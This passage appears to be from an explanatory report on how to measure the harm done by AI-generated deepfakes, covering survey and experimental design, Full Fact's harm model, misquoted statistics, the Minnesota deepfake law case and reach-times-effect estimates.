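Researchers have to ask the people in the videos instead. A survey could ask whether anyone has made a sexual deepfake of the respondent and what happened afterwards. Some victims won't know a video exists, so the survey will miss them. Careless answers are also a serious problem, because the experience is rare. If it has happened to 1% of people, 90% of them report it and 2% of everyone else wrongly says "yes", the survey's estimate will be 2.9%. Follow-up questions about when it happened and how the respondent found out would help identify careless answers.

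### Whether the effects are small, brief or artificial

A sceptic could reply that a fake does little harm once people know it is fake. Viewers of the Carter video knew almost nothing else about him, so a confession was bound to influence them, whereas voters know much more about famous politicians. The Elizabeth Warren deepfake lowered her rating by only 4.5 points out of 100, even without a label. But losses can be larger than average among particular groups, such as the supporters of Pelosi and Buma.

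The damage may also be brief. Hameleers and colleagues found that it had largely faded by the end of the week. This is evidence against the idea that people forget a video was fake but remember its message, which would have made the damage last or grow. In *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream*, a follow-up with 300 people found no lasting effect on beliefs or memories after the researchers had explained the deception. Few people who see a fake online get such a direct explanation. A fake that appears the day before an election could affect votes even if its effect disappears within a week. Studies of viewers' opinions also don't measure how long the subject of a sexual deepfake suffers.

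Laboratory conditions could bias the results either way. Spearing and colleagues kept their warning on the screen for at least five seconds, but people may not notice a small label on social media, so real labels may work less well. Researchers also choose fakes that could do harm, so their experiments may overstate the harm done by typical fakes. Tech Policy Press' *Scrutinizing the many faces of political deepfakes* describes a study of a deepfake database in which most political examples were not meant to mislead anyone, and many aimed to improve a candidate's image.

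Together, the experiments are good evidence that labeling a fake doesn't immediately remove its influence, but there is only weak evidence that a fake does lasting damage to a politician when viewers know it is fake.

### Outcomes to add to a survey

To detect these harms, a survey needs questions about more than belief, and most of them need a comparison group:

| Harm | What to ask | Whom to compare |
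|---|---|---|
| Lower opinion of the person in a fake | A rating from 0 to 100, and willingness to vote for or hire them | People shown a labelled fake and people shown nothing |
| Doubt about genuine recordings | Whether a genuine clip is real, and whether what it shows is true | People who did and didn't read a warning or denial |
| Sexual deepfakes | Whether it has happened to the respondent, and what followed | Victims and similar people it hasn't happened to |

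Questions about authenticity should come last, because asking whether a video is fake can itself make people suspicious. Ternovski and colleagues asked them at the end of the survey for this reason. The wording also needs testing. In one experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky asked whether the video showed "what actually happened", to learn whether people thought somebody had manipulated it. They discarded the results because some participants answered about the noise covering the words, and others objected that a man describing a bribe isn't the same as footage of one.

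Measuring damage to a reputation takes a large sample. If ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points, a pollster needs about 600 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 4.5 points, the size of the Warren effect. If a label removed two thirds of that drop, detecting the remaining 1.5 points would take about 5,500 people in each group. Interviewing the same people again a week later would show whether the damage lasts, but the first survey would have to be larger to allow for those who don't return.

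## Full Fact's study of harm and the evidence a policy needs

Researchers can judge what each fake might lead people to do, instead of asking viewers how it affected them. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact did this with the University of Westminster, for the UK government's AI Security Institute. *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* covers 112 items made or altered with AI, including videos, audio clips, pictures and false statements from chatbots. People across the UK saw them tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. Full Fact judged that 46 of the items (41%) had a substantive potential for harm or had already contributed to it, and that the other 66 (59%) had little or no such potential.

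### How the model classifies a fake

The model behind these judgements comes from Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former journalist who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. It draws on a comparison of 250 inaccurate claims, some of which had caused harm while similar ones had not. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) defines harm as an injury to somebody's interests that others can verify objectively, such as illness, violence, damage to a business or distorted public policy. A false belief or a fleeting emotional reaction doesn't count as harm by itself.

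Fact-checkers ask three questions about each claim:

1. If people believed it, would they misunderstand something important? A report of an air crash that names the wrong type of plane is only narrowly inaccurate, but a report that names the wrong winner of an election is substantively false.
2. Do enough people believe it to cause a particular harm?
3. Do those people have the means and the motive to act on it, either now or after hearing similar claims again?

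The model also requires earlier research showing that claims of the same kind have caused such harm before.

The number of believers it takes to cause harm varies widely. A boycott hurts a large company only if thousands of people join it. But in 2016, many thousands of Americans believed a false story about child abusers in a Washington pizza restaurant, and just one of them attacked it. A survey could help predict a boycott but not an attack like this, because the share of people who believe a story gives almost no indication of whether one of them will turn violent.

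Some claims can do harm even if nobody believes them. Cunliffe-Jones cites false stories that distress people already traumatised by earlier events, and clickbait that spreads a computer virus. Sexual deepfakes seem to be another case.

For most other claims, fact-checkers have to judge how many people believe them mainly from comments and other online reactions. Cunliffe-Jones calls these reliable indicators of belief, but cites a study that used digital records to predict people's private traits, which is a different task. Comments can be as misleading as survey answers, because people use both to express political hostility. If the comments are inconclusive, fact-checkers consider how plausible, emotional, familiar and easy to follow the claim is, and how credible its source seems. These features can make a claim more believable, but they don't show how many people believed it.

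### What the 41% represents

Full Fact found that 94 of the 112 items were substantively false and 18 were only narrowly inaccurate. Under the model, a narrowly inaccurate item has no substantive potential for harm as misinformation, so all 46 potentially harmful items should be among the 94. That leaves 48 that would seriously mislead anyone who believed them but would probably do no harm.

Full Fact also stresses that more than four in five items gave the public another reason to distrust information. This figure comes from the model's assumption that every substantively false item has this effect, not from a measurement of trust. Cunliffe-Jones describes the effect of each such item as tiny.

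The potential harms included unrest, scams, abuse, damage to health and changes in political attitudes. Full Fact counted 58 possible outcomes, so some items had more than one. Of these, 39 could have affected all or a large part of society, ten a particular group, eight individuals in general and one a specific person. The society-wide outcomes are the most alarming but the hardest to check. A bank has a record of money a victim sends to a scammer, but a change in attitudes to climate policy can have dozens of causes.

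The selection of items also limits what can be concluded from the 41%. Full Fact calls the collection a snapshot, not an exhaustive sample. Like the videos in the Which? test, it isn't a random sample of the fakes in circulation. Fact-checkers also have good reason to focus on claims that are spreading or look dangerous, and Cunliffe-Jones designed the model to help them do so.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 AI-generated fakes circulated and only 200 of them, or 2%, had any potential for harm. If 46 of those 200 and 66 of the 9,800 harmless ones ended up in the collection, 41% of the collection would be potentially harmful, compared with 2% of all the fakes. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) also reports that AI-generated material makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. That figure needs the same caution, because it describes the charity's workload,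 not the share of false information that involves AI.

### Why potential for harm is not observed harm

A fake can have obvious potential for harm without any sign that it did much. Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026) describes one that Full Fact discussed in another report. Three days before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake falsely claimed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, and attracted hundreds of thousands of views within days. A supporter who believed it would have had no reason to vote, so a fact-checker would have been right to treat it as dangerous. Connolly won anyway, though an unknown number of her supporters may have stayed at home.

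Cunliffe-Jones compares the model to weather forecasting, which improved as meteorologists got better data and better models. Forecasters can also check every prediction against the weather that followed, but nobody has yet checked the harm model's predictions this way. Cunliffe-Jones lists an independent comparison with real outcomes as work still to do, along with making sure that different fact-checkers reach the same judgements. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* reports on a six-month trial with three fact-checking organisations in 2024. The trial found that the model helped them focus on the claims with the most potential for harm, but it didn't establish whether the predictions were right.

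To test the predictions, researchers would have to track both the items judged potentially harmful and those judged harmless. Suppose they found that 6 of Full Fact's 46 potentially harmful items had contributed to a verified harm, compared with 1 of the other 66. The model would then be a good guide to which fakes deserve attention, since the items rated potentially harmful would be almost nine times as likely to do harm. But 40 of the 46 would have done no known harm, so it would be badly wrong to quote the 41% as the share of AI-generated fakes that hurt people. Fact-checks complicate the test, because a quick correction might prevent the harm and make a sound prediction look mistaken.

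### How the 15% changed on its way into a policy report

Survey figures can also change their meaning as people quote them. Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024), in *Behind the Deepfake*, surveyed 1,403 UK adults from Prolific's opt-in panel in May and June 2024. They asked whether respondents had personally encountered six types of deepfake, three of which they classed as harmful. The "yes" answers for those three were:

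| Type of deepfake | Say they have encountered it |
|---|---|
| Pornographic, made without the person's consent | 18.8% |
| Other potentially harmful, such as health misinformation | 15.8% |
| Fraud using the identity of somebody they know | 9.0% |
| Average of the three | 14.5% |

The paper rounds this average and reports that "on average" 15% of people had been exposed to harmful deepfakes. Readers could easily mistake this for the share who had encountered at least one type, which is between 18.8% and 43.6%, depending on how much the three groups overlap.

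The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of AI risks written partly for policymakers, cites the survey for the claim that 15% of UK adults say they have seen deepfake pornographic images. The correct figure is 18.8%. The 15% figure is an average across three different experiences, one of which is seeing such images.

The Christian Institute's *One in six UK adults report seeing deepfake porn*, a news item based on the Safety Report, then changed the meaning of the number again. It states that 15% of adults "have seen such content", although the figure measures only how many say they have.

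The four-point error is unlikely to have affected any decision. Treating self-reports as facts is a more serious problem, because respondents were asked about images made with AI and without consent, and viewers often can't know whether an image meets either condition. Sippy and colleagues acknowledge that people may report too much or too little. They ran a placebo check, but only on named deepfakes of politicians. On average, 9.1% of respondents said they had come across each real deepfake and 3.5% said so of each invented one, so false recognition may account for nearly two fifths of the reported exposure to the real ones. It is unknown how a similar check would have changed the 18.8% figure.

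Two other figures in the Safety Report call for similar caution. It says that 2.2% of more than 16,000 people in ten countries reported that somebody had made intimate images of them without consent. If 1% of the people this had never happened to said "yes" by mistake, they would make up nearly half of that 2.2%. The Safety Report also says that warning labels raised accuracy at identifying AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%. The higher figure matches the Tom Cruise experiment. In the published version of that experiment, the warned and unwarned groups answered different questions, so the comparison is doubtful.

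The Safety Report acknowledges that most evidence of harm from AI-generated fakes comes from databases of reported incidents, not from systematic studies of the population.

### The evidence in Minnesota's deepfake case

Opponents of a rule can challenge the evidence for it in court. In May 2023, Minnesota made it a crime to spread a deepfake within 90 days before an election if the person shown did not consent and the aim was to injure a candidate or influence the result. The law, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), covers only material so realistic that "a reasonable person would believe" it showed something the person really said or did. Under a 2024 amendment, a candidate who breaks the law must also give up the nomination or office.

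Christopher Kohls makes political parodies, including a 2024 video in which an AI-generated Kamala Harris says things she never said. Kohls labelled it a parody, but Elon Musk shared it without mentioning this, and Mary Franson, a Republican in the state legislature, shared Musk's post. In Kohls v. Ellison, Kohls and Franson sued the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

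Ellison's evidence of harm included declarations by two academics, Jevin West of the University of Washington and Jeff Hancock of Stanford, which mostly gave general background on AI, deepfakes and the dangers to democracy. A filing by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024) quotes Ellison's argument that "counterspeech is insufficient to combat the unique harms that deepfakes inflict". Counterspeech means answering false speech with more speech, such as a denial or a fact-check.

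Judge Laura Provinzino of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ruled on the declarations in January 2025, in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*. She accepted West's as general education for the court but excluded Hancock's, which cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. Hancock had drafted it with the help of the AI model GPT-4o and not checked the references. Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent, but wrote that citing fake sources under penalty of perjury "shatters his credibility with this Court". She also refused to let Ellison submit a corrected version.

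According to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*, one of the non-existent articles was titled "The Influence of Deepfake Videos on Political Attitudes and Behavior". The state needed evidence on exactly that subject, and real experiments on it existed. But Provinzino ruled on Hancock's reliability and made no finding that deepfakes are harmless.

She did treat the effectiveness of counterspeech as a factual question that bears on whether the law is constitutional. In some of the experiments described earlier, fact-checks repaired most of the damage to a politician's reputation, but in others they did not. A headline estimate of how many voters deepfakes have fooled would not help either side of the constitutional argument, because it doesn't measure whether replies work.

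Surveys could also mislead a court about what a "reasonable person" would believe. A lawyer who showed that 30% of respondents believed a video would not have proved it was realistic, because just as many respondents believed the comedy skit about Elizabeth Warren.

The law remains in force. Provinzino declined to suspend it in January 2025, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision on 9 February 2026, allowing the state to keep enforcing the law during the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court held that Kohls could not challenge the law, because it doesn't cover videos labelled as parody. Franson could, but had waited 16 months before asking for the law to be suspended. The appeals court has since refused to rehear the case, which is on hold for possible coordination with a challenge by Musk's company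 X Corp., according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

The dispute in X Corp.'s case has also been about who may sue. FindLaw reports that in December 2025 Provinzino ruled out one of X Corp.'s claims, which was based on a federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. In Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, Ellison argues that X Corp. has not shown a credible threat of prosecution. No court has ruled in either case on whether the law is constitutional. Courts elsewhere have gone further. Kohls won a temporary block on a similar California law in October 2024. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that a federal judge sided with a political committee accused of breaking Montana's law in September 2026.

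### Multiplying reach by effect

To estimate the harm a falsehood does across a whole country, researchers need to know how many people saw it and how much it changed them. Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand combined the two in a study of Covid-19 vaccine stories on Facebook, published in *Science* in 2024. It had three steps:

1. In experiments, they measured how much 130 vaccine-related stories changed people's intention to get vaccinated, compared with a control group.
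2. They used those results to predict the effect of about 13,000 other stories that Americans had shared on Facebook in early 2021.
3. They multiplied each story's predicted effect by the number of people who had seen it, according to Facebook's own data.

Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false received 0.3% of the views. Allen and colleagues estimated that these stories lowered vaccination intentions by 0.05 percentage points per American Facebook user, while unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines lowered them by 2.28 points, 46 times as much. The flagged stories were more harmful per view, but far fewer people saw them. One accurate headline, about a doctor who died after a vaccination, reached several times as many people as all the flagged stories combined.

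A list of flagged fakes, such as Full Fact's, could therefore leave out the material that does most of the damage. However, the estimates measure intentions to get vaccinated rather than actual vaccinations, and they rest on the assumption that a story has the same effect on somebody scrolling through Facebook as on a paid participant who has to read it.

The same method can be applied to an invented AI-generated video in which a health official tells people to stop taking a common medicine. The country has 40 million adults, and the video reaches 20% of them. An experiment finds that it raises belief in the claim by six percentage points, and 5% of the new believers act on it:

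40,000,000 × 0.20 × 0.06 × 0.05 = 24,000 people

So 8 million adults see the video, 480,000 of them come to believe the claim because of it, and 24,000 stop taking the medicine. If only 0.5% of new believers act instead of 5%, the answer falls to 2,400. Each row below changes one input and leaves the others as they were:

| Input changed | People who act |
|---|---|
| None | 24,000 |
| 0.5% of new believers act, not 5% | 2,400 |
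| The true rise in belief is 2 points, not 6 | 8,000 |
| The true rise in belief is 10 points, not 6 | 40,000 |
| Reach comes from a poll in which 43% say they saw it | 51,600 |
| The share who believe (42%) replaces the rise in belief | 168,000 |

The range from 2 to 10 points is realistic. If belief rose from 20% to 26% in an experiment with about 770 people in each group, the margin of error on this six-point rise would be about four points.

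The last row uses the level of belief instead of the difference the video made, which makes the harm look seven times as large.

The share of people who act is usually the least certain input. Experiments can measure belief within minutes, but few follow people long enough to see what they do. What counts as acting also matters, since 24,000 people sharing a post is much less serious than 24,000 people giving up a medicine.

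### The dispute over total harm

Researchers disagree about how large the total would be for misinformation in general. Ceren Budak and four colleagues, including Watts, argued in *Nature* in 2024 that public debate overstates it. They reviewed studies of what people see online and concluded that most people see little false or inflammatory content, and that most exposure is among a small fringe already motivated to look for it. They also objected to blaming social media for broad problems such as polarisation without evidence that it causes them.

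In the same journal that year, Ullrich Ecker and six colleagues warned that misinformation is a bigger threat to democracy than sceptics suppose. One of them was Stephan Lewandowsky, who worked on the John Carter experiments. They pointed to the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 American election, which damaged trust in elections and helped bring a mob to the Capitol. They argued that the difficulty of isolating the effect of a single falsehood doesn't mean the combined effect of many is small.

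The two groups partly count different things. Studies that find low exposure usually count visits to unreliable websites or views of flagged posts. The stolen-election claim reached nearly everybody because a president repeated it and ordinary news outlets reported it. Americans could therefore see very little of the first kind of misinformation and still see a great deal of the second.

They also differ over how much a small audience matters. Suppose the medicine video's 8 million views come from 800,000 people who each watch it ten times. If repeat viewings add nothing, the video creates 48,000 new believers instead of 480,000, and 2,400 people act instead of 24,000. The total harm would be just as large only if this smaller audience were ten times as likely to act on the claim. That is possible, because people who seek out such material may be unusually committed. But many of them may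 already believe the claim, in which case the video would change fewer minds. Budak and colleagues accept that the risk is greatest in the fringe, and want platforms held accountable for what heavy consumers see.

Neither paper settles how much harm AI-generated fakes do. Both are about misinformation in general and appeared before today's video generators. Budak and colleagues have the better evidence on how much false content the average person sees, but an average can't rule out serious harm to a few people, such as the victims of scams and sexual deepfakes.

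### A minimum design for policy evidence

A study meant to support a rule should measure what the fake changes, for whom and by how much. It needs at least these eight parts:

| Part | What the researchers should do | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | Decide at random who sees the fake | Blaming the fake for beliefs people had anyway |
| True items | Mix in genuine clips on similar subjects | Mistaking suspicion for skill |
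| Reversed wording | Give half the sample the opposite statement | Counting people who agree with anything |
| Certainty | Ask how sure people are, then ask again later | Counting guesses as beliefs |
| Sound panel | Use a probability panel, or check an opt-in one with trap questions | Counting careless or false respondents |
| Exposure data | Get viewing records from platforms or volunteers | Relying on memory |
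| Outcomes beyond belief | Measure reputation, trust in real footage and behaviour | Missing harm that doesn't depend on belief |
| Reported range | Publish the results under each reasonable assumption | Making one percentage look more certain than it is |

For fakes about politicians, it is also worth testing for partisan answers, with a request for honesty or a payment for accuracy.

Most of this is affordable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in belief from 20% to 26%, researchers need about 770 people in each group. If 30% drop out before a second interview, researchers should start with about 1,100 in each group, or 2,200 in total. Sippy and colleagues paid each participant £1.05 for a seven-minute survey. At that rate, paying all 2,200 people for one interview would cost about £2,300, before the platform's fees. A probability panel would cost much more. Exposure data may be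 the hardest part to get because platforms hold most of it. Budak and colleagues call on platforms to share more of it with outside researchers.

The comparison group should depend on the rule under discussion. For a rule that applies only to AI, some participants should get the same lie as text, to show whether AI makes it worse. For a labelling rule, some should see the fake with a label that looks like the real one and is as easy to miss. Testing a label takes a larger sample. If the label cut the rise in belief from six percentage points to three, researchers would need about 3,200 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. For a law against sexual deepfakes, researchers should ask victims what happened to them.

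The range should cover every uncertain input, not just the margin of error. Suppose viewing records show that the video about the medicine reached between 10% and 20% of adults, the experiment finds that it raises belief by 2 to 10 points, and between 0.5% and 5% of new believers act. The number of people who stop taking the medicine could then be anywhere from 400 to 40,000. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the true number is probably well inside that range. The share of believers who act is the most uncertain input, with a tenfold difference between its low and high values, so it is the one to study next. Pharmacy records could help to narrow it.
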